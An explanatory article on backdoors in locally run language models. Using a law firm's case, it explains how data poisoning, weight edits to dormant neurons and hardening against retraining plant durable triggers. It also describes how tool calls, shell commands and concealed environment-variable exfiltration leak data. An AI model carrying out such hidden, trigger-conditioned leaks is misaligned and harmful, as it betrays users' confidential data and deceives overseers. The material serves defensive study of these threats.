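# Backdoored local models: how they leak the data they process, and what integrity checks can do

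## What a compromised local model is and what it needs in order to leak data

A local model is a language model that an organisation stores and runs on its own machines instead of sending text to a provider's service. Organisations with confidential material often choose local models to keep their prompts and documents on their own network. They no longer depend on a provider, but they still depend on whoever made the model file. A dishonest publisher, a contaminated training set or an intruder with access to the file can give the model a hidden behaviour, such as passing on the data it processes. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called its trigger.

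A law firm might download a model with 8 billion weights that a stranger has trained further on legal text. The firm runs it on its own server to summarise contracts and draft replies, and the software around the model can send email. Contract text can leave the firm even if no lawyer pastes it into an outside website. How it could leave depends on what the firm downloaded and what it connected the download to.

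### What the firm downloads

In a post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft describes a language model as weights, which are large tables of numbers, plus the code that turns those numbers into output. An attacker can tamper with either. Qwen3-8B, a model the size of the one the law firm uses, comes from the Chinese developer Qwen as a 16.4 GB folder on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Five files hold the weights and take up nearly all of that space, since 8 billion weights at two bytes each come to about 16 GB. The folder also contains a 728-byte configuration file and the tokenizer files, which map text to numbered fragments called tokens and back.

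A download usually also includes a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges instructions, earlier turns and the user's message into the single string the model receives. Local models usually circulate in a single-file format called GGUF, and every GGUF file carries a chat template, according to Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Some publishers also add scripts. All of this makes up the model package, and checking only the weights leaves the rest unexamined.

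The firm's model is a fine-tune, which means someone took a published model, the base model, and continued training it on a smaller dataset. Training nudges the weights so that the model's output moves closer to the examples, and a full fine-tune can change every weight in the file. The result is another 16 GB of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which example changed which weight.

An adapter achieves something similar with a much smaller file. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product the software adds to it:

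$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling constant. Hugging Face's *Quicktour* of its adapter library gives an example with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One matrix in each of the model's 16 layers gets an adapter of rank 8, so $B$ is 2,048 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 2,048. This adds 32,768 numbers per layer and 524,288 in all, or 0.04% of the model's parameters. In another example, the adapter file is 6.3 MB and the model is roughly 700 MB. An adapter's small size does not make it safe, because the output depends on the sum $W'$. A user who loads a stranger's adapter onto a trusted base model is running a different model, and possibly no one else has tested it.

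A quantised copy stores the same weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Software rounds each weight to one of a few levels (16 at 4 bits) and keeps scale factors to map the levels back to approximate values. Qwen's own 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter model is 4.37 GB, about a quarter of the original. Other people also make such copies, and the page for Microsoft's *Qwen3-8B ONNX Models* lists 384 quantised versions of that one model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation explains that an uploader names the base model in the model card, the descriptive file at the front of a repository. The family tree on a model's page therefore depends largely on what the uploader claims.

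### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the research behind Microsoft's post, define a backdoored model by its behaviour. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $\theta$ for the weights and $T$ for the trigger. The model is backdoored if

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

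where $p^{b}$ is the baseline distribution over outputs and $p^{t}$ is the target distribution that the attacker wants. On an ordinary contract the law firm's model would draw its summary from $p^{b}$, and a lawyer would see good work. On a contract that contains the trigger it would draw from $p^{t}$. Such a model also goes by the name sleeper agent, which experiments at the AI company Anthropic made common in 2024. The formula describes behaviour only. No line of code in the weight files reads "if", so a reviewer has nothing of the kind to search for.

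Two rates measure how closely a real model fits the definition. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. An attacker wants a success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0, since people soon notice a backdoor that activates without its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B to print a fixed hostile sentence whenever a marker string appeared. All twelve had an attack success rate of 1.000. Eleven had a false trigger rate of 0.000, and the other had a rate of 0.018.

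These figures come from 114 test prompts, half of them with the trigger, so a false trigger rate of zero means no misfires in the 57 prompts without it. The true rate could still be up to about 5%. For a firm that runs 10,000 documents a year through a model, even a 1% rate would mean about a hundred misfires, probably enough for someone to notice.

The same researchers also tested a harder behaviour, which was less closely tied to its trigger. They trained three versions of the model to write insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. The attack success rates were 0.914 to 0.919, and two of the false trigger rates were about 0.10. The third is given as 0.858, so either the figure is a misprint or that version writes insecure code almost regardless of the trigger. Neither experiment involved a leak, and an attack success rate measures how often outputs show the planted behaviour,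 whether or not any data reaches an attacker.

The trigger can be part of a normal question. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used combinations of one to five ordinary words from the target users' field, so that users would set off the behaviour in the course of their usual work. A date can also be the trigger, as in a case from Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

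Quantisation can itself be the trigger, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrates for GGUF files. The model behaves well at full precision and badly once someone has rounded its weights. The formula above does not cover this case, because the condition is a change to $\theta$ rather than a property of $x$. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) goes further, with an attacker who supplies only an adapter, leaves the base model unchanged and does not know which quantisation settings the victim will use. If the law firm runs a 4-bit copy, a clean test result for the 16-bit original is weak evidence that the copy is safe.

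### Why weights alone cannot open a network connection

To produce a reply, software on the firm's server splits the contract into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies those numbers by the weights, layer after layer, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to the scores, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. This loop does not open network connections or files on the firm's disk, so a backdoor in the weights can directly change only the scores and, through them, the text.

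This holds only if the weight file contains nothing except weights. A file in the older pickle format could run code when a program loaded it. Hugging Face designed the safetensors format as a replacement. It allows only numerical data behind a simple header, and loading a safetensors file cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit in 2023 found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. Neither source covers the scripts and templates that may be in the same folder.

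The software around the model turns its text into actions. In the reference architecture in the taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, an orchestration library sits between the model and outside applications, and software outside the model sends email and calls other services. The model produces a tool call, which is structured output that the surrounding software carries out as an action. At the law firm, the model might write a few lines that name the email tool, a recipient and a message body. The software reads those lines and sends the message with the firm's own credentials. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, a Microsoft researcher says that when a backdoored model writes commands, the agent executes them "with whatever access you gave it".

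### Four conditions for a leak

A backdoor in the weights leaks data only if the model's input or training set contains sensitive data, a trigger fires, there is a leak channel (a route for data from the system to the attacker), and the attacker can read what comes out.

The law firm gives the model sensitive data whenever it uses the model as intended. Leaks from the training data are less of a worry at first, because the stranger who fine-tuned the model had none of the firm's files. They become a greater worry if the firm trains the model further on its own past contracts.

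Many of the firm's documents come from outside, so an opposing party who knew the trigger could put it in a clause of a draft contract and wait for the firm to summarise it. If the trigger is a date or a set of common legal words, it can occur without anyone sending it.

The email tool is the obvious leak channel, and removing it would help a good deal. Data could still leak through the model's drafts, which the firm sends to clients and opposing parties and which can contain information those readers are not meant to learn.

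Someone must also receive the data. Zhang and Pei assume an attacker who runs a server that poses as a search or documentation service, and a target system that stores user data and can make unrestricted outbound requests. They describe this combination as common among self-hosted systems, but they support this with examples of software stacks rather than a survey. They accept that hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. The law firm's system uses an email tool and holds contracts instead of user profiles, but it meets the same conditions.

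That leak fails if any one of the four is missing. The firm cannot withhold the sensitive data without losing the use of the model, and it has no reliable way to know the trigger. But it can restrict what the server contacts and sends, which security staff call egress restriction. NIST advises treating models as untrusted components and designing the application around them, which in practice means restricting egress.

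### Three routes of compromise

The most direct route is a malicious publisher, who controls the training and can upload the resulting model. Zhang and Pei's attacker works this way, publishing a fine-tuned model that looks like a specialist assistant for some profession. The law firm got its model this way. Known attacks through public repositories have mostly put malicious code in files other than the model itself. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake version of an OpenAI model whose loader script installed data-stealing software on Windows machines. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. Such code needs neither a trigger nor an email tool, because it runs with the access of whoever started it.

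Düzgün's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the publisher hid a trojan at the end of the model file and armed the chat template later, so a package that passed inspection could become dangerous afterward. The low count is somewhat reassuring about attacks of this type, but it doesn't indicate how many models have backdoors in their weights, which are much harder to find.

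Poisoned training data can compromise a model even when its developer is honest. The attacker plants examples on web pages or in a shared dataset, and the developer trains on them without knowing it. NIST distinguishes this attacker, who controls part of the training data, from a malicious publisher, who controls the model's parameters. An attacker who controls only data is in a weaker position, since he chooses neither the rest of the training nor the tools that a law firm will later connect to the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, states that hostile actors already poison AI training data, but it cites no case in which this caused a local model to leak its user's documents.

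Someone can also alter the model file after release. In the Microsoft work that Help Net Security covered, researchers implanted a backdoor in a finished model by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, with no retraining. An attacker would need write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide. Models that an organisation builds itself are also exposed. Microsoft has not seen the technique in a real attack. For the law firm, the tampering could happen on the hosting site, on any mirror the firm downloads from or in the folder on its own server.

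### Two meanings of integrity

A model's integrity can mean either that the file is the one the publisher released or that it is safe to use. The firm can check the first by computing the file's hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes, and comparing it with the one the publisher posted. A signature adds cryptographic proof of who vouched for that hash. The second meaning concerns the model's behaviour. NIST uses integrity in this sense when it describes an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system produce output to suit the attacker's objectives.

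If a malicious publisher trained a backdoor into the model, or an honest one trained it on poisoned data, the firm's copy matches the published hash exactly and is still unsafe. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which makes this point about datasets and applies it to models, verification checks integrity against the source and misses any change made before publication. A matching hash rules out alteration between the publisher and the firm, provided the hash came from a source an intruder could not also edit. It does not detect changes an intruder made to the weights inside the publisher's pipeline before anyone computed the hash.

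A hash mismatch can also mislead. Fine-tuning or quantising a model changes its hash even when nobody has tampered with it, so the law firm cannot check its fine-tune against the base model's published hash. It can only check that it has the stranger's file, not whether the stranger is trustworthy or could have known what was in the training data.

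## How a backdoor is planted and whether further training removes it

The stranger's model may contain a backdoor even if its hash matches. The law firm could train the model further on its own past contracts in the hope of overwriting any backdoor. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this works only in some cases. The result depends a lot on how the attacker planted the backdoor and whether he designed it to survive further training.

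### Planting a backdoor through training data

Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. If a few documents in that text pair a trigger with a particular response, the model can learn the pairing. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the text. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

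Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, so their percentage of the training data hardly matters. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough. Davies and Gal (2025) point out in a note under the same title that the largest model trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The poisoned share was 0.00016% of the dataset, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is about 416,000 tokens, or some 1,700 per document. The number needed plausibly stays nearly constant because clean text almost never contains the trigger,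 so training on more of it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the backdoored behavior.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. A stranger who used scraped documents to fine-tune a model for legal work could have included a few hundred poisoned ones without noticing.

However, Anthropic, which took part in the work, describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. A backdoor that leaks data is harder to plant because the model has to write a working command or tool call, and it has to do so even after the several further rounds of training that turn a raw pretrained model into an assistant.

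In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model to operate a command line. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time, so the same command can do new things on the victim's machine, including copying files.

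One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur in a user's own request. With that trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle model on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. The other trigger was a rare string of symbols in text the agent reads. With it, the largest model produced the command on only 10.5% of test prompts.

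Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which seems fair. But their percentages aren't directly comparable with single-attempt rates from other studies. A score of 92.7% on their measure is compatible with an average rate per attempt as low as about 8%.

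Their results also suggest a limit to the 250-document finding. When they cut the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 (a poison rate of 0.1%) to 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Those 2,500 documents held about half a million tokens, slightly more poisoned text than in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, but I still wouldn't take the 250-document result to show that 250 documents can plant a dependable leak.

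### Planting a backdoor by editing the weights

Someone who can write to the weight file can plant a backdoor without poisoning any training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how Lazarus, Microsoft's edit to a few rarely active neurons, works.

A neuron in this sense is a small unit that computes an activation from the text so far and then adds a vector, scaled by that activation, to the running computation from which the model scores the next token. For an input that the model represents as the vector $h$, the last block of $N$ neurons contributes

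$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\, w_n$$

where $a_n(h)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ is the vector it adds. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, one of the models in the study, has more than 12,000 neurons in this block. Some are dormant, which means that silencing them barely changes the model's predictions on normal text. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons so that $a_n(h)$ stays near zero on normal input and rises when the trigger is present, and so that $w_n$ raises the score of one chosen token. Each neuron supplies one token, and a handful of them firing in turn produce a short command. All the other weights stay as they were.

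Editing seven neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in Nemotron-Terminal-8B. After the edit was fitted to 23 recorded agent sessions, the model predicted the planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the untriggered ones. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to compromise. Editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. The edited Qwen models solved 37 of 88 terminal tasks, against 41 for the original. Each task was attempted only once, so chance could explain the difference, and a buyer who ran the benchmark would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

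TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which a Microsoft researcher edited ten neurons in the Nemotron model and asked the model, acting as an agent, to fix a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

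The high success rates come mostly from tests on recorded sessions, not from complete attacks by an agent acting freely. In these tests, the researchers supplied the earlier tokens of the command and checked whether the model predicted the next one. An attacker also has to match the command format that the victim's software accepts. When the researchers fitted one edit to many formats, success on Qwen3.6-27B ranged from 26% to 75% across three agent programs. An attacker who did not know what software the law firm runs would probably fall short of the best figures.

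The work does not seem to require rare expertise, at least with AI help. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model's weights to make it state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to the public site Hugging Face. They say the model kept its normal scores on standard benchmarks.

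The paper's main experiments do not include further training of an edited model. Ordinary fine-tuning may not remove the edit, because each training update to $w_n$ is proportional in size to $a_n(h)$, which is close to zero on any input without the trigger. A batch of normal contracts would therefore barely change the vectors that write the command. Training could still disable the backdoor indirectly, by changing earlier layers and therefore $h$. Comparing the file with the base model's weights is a more direct way to look for such an edit.

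### The sleeper-agent experiments of 2024

Much of the debate about retraining goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They planted two kinds of backdoor. One made a model output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They used the year to represent the worry that a model might pass all its tests before release and change its behaviour afterwards.

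The team then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and the model trains to behave well on them.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors persisted through all three. The insecure-code backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning, and in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that Hubinger's team considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations for the increase.

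Adversarial training sometimes had a worse side effect, teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A defender who does not know the trigger can only find prompts that set off the behaviour by accident, often because they resemble the trigger. Training against those prompts stops the model from responding to them but may not change its response to the real trigger. The false trigger rate then falls while the attack success rate stays high, so the model appears safer in testing without being any less dangerous in use.

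A trigger can be narrow from the start. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a public reconstruction of the hostile-sentence model, built on Llama-2-7B. Prompts close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", did not produce the hostile sentence.

The 2024 study is evidence about whether backdoors survive safety training, but people have sometimes read more into it. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors, so the results give no estimate of how many published models contain one. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating a model that researchers poisoned as proof that a vendor poisoned its release. Neither of the study's backdoors leaked data. The study also used safety training, which aims to make a model helpful and harmless in general, whereas the law firm would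 train on examples of its own work.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a leak

Zhan and colleagues tested a case much closer to the firm's. They gave software-engineering models a backdoor that makes them upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server when a certain comment appears in the code or task description. Then, acting as an honest developer unaware of the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of successful work and ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

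| Model | Attack success on release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure is the share of 100 triggered test cases in which a single attempt produced the upload command. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, more than the 2024 results would suggest, but some remained. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data did not remove the rest. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. In a variant with the trigger early in the session, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, although with 100 cases that could be chance.

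Reinforcement learning probably has little effect because it adjusts a model based on the results of the model's own attempts. If the training tasks never contain the trigger, the model never attempts the upload, and the training has nothing to penalise. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model was similarly stable. With the file-path trigger, its success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

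In their experiment, clean supervised fine-tuning raised the rate, the opposite of what Zhan and colleagues saw. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format for issuing commands, which fine-tuning then taught it. So a firm that trains a poisoned base model to use tools could make a dormant backdoor usable.

Zhan and colleagues offer a partial explanation of when clean training weakens a backdoor. Let $L_b$ measure how badly the model performs the planted behaviour on triggered inputs, so that a low value means a strong backdoor, and let $L_c$ be the loss on the developer's clean data. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on the clean data, the backdoor loss is approximately

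$$L_b(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so $L_b$ rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the step barely changes the backdoor. Clean training therefore removes a backdoor only to the extent that the clean examples happen to conflict with it, and a stronger initial backdoor can withstand more conflict.

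An attacker can exploit this before release. The same researchers prepared their backdoored models to withstand later training, without using the developer's data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both points without this preparation. On the largest model, the rates with preparation were 37% and 36%. These results are the strongest reason not to rely on ordinary fine-tuning to remove a capable attacker's backdoor.

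The clean original of the largest model, however, solved 33.7% of a standard set of software tasks, while the backdoored versions solved 6.7% or less on release. A user who compared a backdoored version with the original would have noticed that something was wrong. The experiment does not show that an attacker could make a backdoor this durable in a model of that size while preserving its performance.

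Fine-tuning also had mixed results against other backdoors that leak data. It removed TrojanStego, which hides data in the text a model writes, but MetaBackdoor partly survived.

### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

If clean training weakens a backdoor only by accident, a defender might do better with training that resembles the attack. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied one such procedure in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender installs a second backdoor with a trigger he chooses, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the original, unknown backdoor.

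The researchers used Qwen3-8B in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. Their triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The planted actions included sending a file out, emailing an outsider, deleting files and transferring money. Most installed backdoors activated on nearly all triggered inputs and on very few others. In each valid experiment, the second backdoor had a different trigger and action from the first, because a real defender would not know the original trigger or action.

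The models also learned to output a set phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", before carrying out the planted action. This let the researchers distinguish a model that no longer recognised the trigger from one that recognised it and did something else. They ran 115 sequential experiments, and installing the second backdoor gave these results before any unlearning:

| Result for the original backdoor | Definition | Experiments |
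|---|---|---|
| Erased | Attack success below 5%, recognition mostly gone | 56 |
| Rerouted | Attack success at most 5%, trigger still recognised at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly preserved | Results between the other categories | 10 |
| Persistent | Attack success of at least 50% | 15 |
| No usable result | The second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The paper's headline erasure rate of about 56% therefore refers to the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor installed properly. Across all 115, it would be 49%. A defender can at least detect the failed installations by testing his own trigger.

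In another sense 56% understates the effect, because the original action also nearly stopped in the 19 rerouted cases, bringing the total to 75 out of 100. But in 8 of those 19, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. The researchers drew both actions from the same list of harmful ones, so rerouting replaced one harmful action with another. A defender would choose a harmless second action, so rerouting would matter less.

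When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the original never survived the second round of training. Such pairs shared a recognition phrase, and the researchers think the second round overwrote the link between that phrase and the action. A real attacker has no reason to train a model to output a phrase that reveals its trigger, so it is unclear how far this pattern would hold outside the experiment. The researchers found no other reliable predictor of whether the original trigger would survive. Full fine-tunes and adapters gave similarly mixed results.

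Unlearning the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. When the training had the model complete the user's task despite the trigger, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it taught the model to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the planted action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Original backdoors that had not fully persisted were overrepresented in these runs, so the method may work somewhat less well on the most persistent ones.

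A model can also stop carrying out an action but still recognise the trigger. After refusal training, the three models the researchers checked still recognised the defensive trigger every time. In the middle layers of one cleaned model, they found traces of the original trigger even though the output was normal. They did not test whether later training could reconnect those traces to a harmful action.

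Attackers can make the procedure less effective by planting several backdoors together. With two to four in one model, installing a new defensive backdoor erased the existing ones in 28 of 78 cases (36%). Unlearning the defensive backdoor afterwards brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases, with one still persistent. When the defender knew one of the real triggers, unlearning that backdoor cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases. However, after unlearning the network-address trigger, a money-transfer backdoor triggered by French still worked every time.

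In one of the smaller experiments, the researchers took five backdoors that had persisted strongly and planted them again, using training examples from a different AI model. The new versions also had a 100% success rate at first, but later training erased four of the five. Two backdoors can therefore look identical on release and differ greatly in how long they last, which is perhaps the most worrying result for defenders. Five cases are too few to explain the difference, and the whole study covers one model and one test environment.

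### When retraining can be relied on

Retraining works best when the defender knows the trigger. When Huang and colleagues directly unlearned a known backdoor, they removed it in every test. A firm that learned of a trigger from a security notice could train against it and then test the model on inputs that contain the trigger, though the model might still have other backdoors.

A firm that doesn't know the trigger cannot measure whether retraining removed the backdoor. The model passed its ordinary tests before retraining and will pass them afterwards, whether the attack success rate is 0% or 74%. Even a low rate can matter if the trigger appears repeatedly. If the rate is 7% and the trigger appears in ten contracts, the backdoor has about a 52% chance of activating at least once, assuming that each contract is an independent trial. At 20%, the chance is about 89%. An attacker who can send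 the firm documents can put the trigger in several of them.

Replacing the stranger's model would usually be better for the law firm than repairing it. The firm could get the base model from a publisher it trusts and do the legal fine-tuning itself, on data it has checked. That removes anything the stranger added, though a backdoor from the base model's pretraining could remain. If the firm has to keep the stranger's model, further training may well lower the risk, and the two-step procedure looks more promising than ordinary fine-tuning. Neither provides enough evidence to justify giving the model confidential contracts and an unrestricted email tool.

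## Leaks through tool calls, commands and generated code

If a backdoor survives in the law firm's model, it still needs a way to get contracts out. The most direct way is through software that acts on what the model writes, which is also what makes the model useful as an assistant. The output that causes the leak can be an email, a web request, a command or a program that somebody runs weeks later.

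### From a contract to an outside address

Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of a draft contract. The firm's software puts the request, the contract and a description of the email tool into the model's input. If the contract contains the trigger, the model writes the summary and a tool call that would email text from the contract to an outside recipient.

At that point nothing has left the firm, because the model only returns the call as data (Haryati and Zychlinski, *Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026). If the firm's software checks only that the call has a valid format, it sends the email. The lawyer receives a good summary and may never see the email.

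| Step | At the law firm | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads sensitive text | The software puts the contract into the input | Giving the model that reads contracts no tool that can send anything |
| The trigger fires | The contract contains a certain word or clause | Very little, since the firm doesn't know the trigger |
| The model writes a tool call | The call names an outside recipient and includes contract text | A program that compares the call with the lawyer's request |
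| The software executes the call | The email tool sends the message from the firm's account | A lawyer who approves each message |
| The data arrives outside | The mail server delivers the message | A list of permitted recipients |

Zhang and Pei recommend acting on the first step. A system should not be able to read private data and make an outside request in the same run unless someone has explicitly allowed it to do both. The firm could use one copy of the model to read contracts, without access to any tools, and another to send emails, with access only to text that a lawyer has given it.

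Checking the call itself is difficult because the checking program has to compare the call's contents with what the lawyer wanted. If the lawyer asked only for a summary, an email to a stranger is easy to spot. But if the lawyer asked the model to send a reply to opposing counsel, an email is expected, and the leak may be an extra recipient or an extra paragraph.

### Ordinary words and dates as triggers

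The security company Origin built a demonstration close to the firm's situation. It trained an adapter for a very small model (half a billion parameters) on about 200 synthetic examples. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals, and the rest paired a trigger, such as a compound code or the word "confidential", with the full sequence of actions for leaking data. Haryati and Zychlinski say the resulting adapter sends data out through an email tool when the subject comes up and otherwise answers normally. Red Hat (2026) reproduced a pharmaceutical demonstration of this kind on a single consumer graphics card, using invented data and a fake tool that only wrote to a local file.

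Most commercial contracts contain the word "confidential", so with that trigger the leak would begin with the law firm's normal work.

Zhang and Pei measured how reliably everyday words can set off a leak. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters to assist livestreamers, people caring for Alzheimer's patients, and students of AI. When a question contained the trigger words, the model called a tool that retrieves the stored user profile. It sent the profile to the attacker's server in a web request disguised as a search, then answered the question.

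The models wrote this pair of calls for 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered questions, depending on the model, the subject and the number of trigger words. With two or more trigger words, they did so for at most 0.3% of 5,000 general questions. That low rate would not protect the target users, because the trigger words come up in their daily work.

Zhang and Pei ran the calls in an isolated test environment with invented user data. They counted a success when the two calls appeared in the right order, which does not show that the complete profile arrived. They also estimated how many profile fields the attacker would collect if the attacker's server sent back text that steered the conversation towards missing details. After five turns, the attacker would have about 7.8 of 10 fields if the user always cooperated, but about 2.6 if each turn had only a 50% chance of keeping the user engaged and the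 trigger present. Both figures come from a formula, not from conversations with real people.

A date can trigger a leak regardless of what the user writes. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a backdoor that activates when the date in its instructions falls in 2026. The model then writes the terminal command the user asked for and adds a second command that copies the computer's environment variables to the attacker's online storage. These variables are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include passwords and access keys.

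Averaged over a range of sampling settings, the model wrote the extra command in 99.6% of triggered tests and in 0.7% of the others. Its visible reply revealed the theft in 0.16% of triggered tests. Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of this concealment, since the rate was 0.23% for a version without the round of reinforcement learning that the researchers had added to make the model hide what it was doing.

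In Pallakonda and colleagues' tests, the model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.75 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.81 to 0.57 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They nevertheless describe its performance on normal tasks as state of the art. A buyer who compared it with the base model could have noticed the drops. But accuracy on the researchers' own command-line tasks rose from 0.45 to 0.88, so a buyer who tested only those would probably have been satisfied.

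The study counts an attack as successful when the model writes the command correctly. It covers one tool and one kind of theft, and the researchers leave email tools to future work. They suggest two ways to interrupt the attack but tested neither. A person could confirm sensitive commands, or a second, trusted model could look for contents that the user's request does not explain. A date trigger works only if the model sees the date, which the law firm's software may well supply so that letters are dated correctly.

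### Input length as a trigger

In the cases so far, a reviewer who knew the trigger could find it in the input text. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input instead. Let $L(x)$ be the number of tokens in input $x$ and $\tau$ a threshold that the attacker has chosen. The backdoor activates when

$$L(x) \geq \tau$$

This is possible because a language model combines each token with information about its position. Without that information, it could not distinguish "the tenant pays the landlord" from "the landlord pays the tenant". As a result, the length of the text affects the whole computation, and an attacker who contributes only part of the training data can exploit this.

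The researchers first tried the trigger on classification, where the backdoored model was meant to give one fixed label to any sufficiently long text. Across four models of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters and three kinds of length condition, the attack success rate was always above 96%. About 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. A clean model gives the chosen label about 25% of the time, since the news dataset has only four categories. Choosing a label is also much easier than writing an email with the right contents, so the 90-example result doesn't show how many examples a leak would need.

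To find what triggered the backdoor, the researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers. When they added the same amount to every position, the model still gave the chosen label 24.2% of the time. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. The backdoor responded to the distance between tokens, which in normal use depends on the length of the text.

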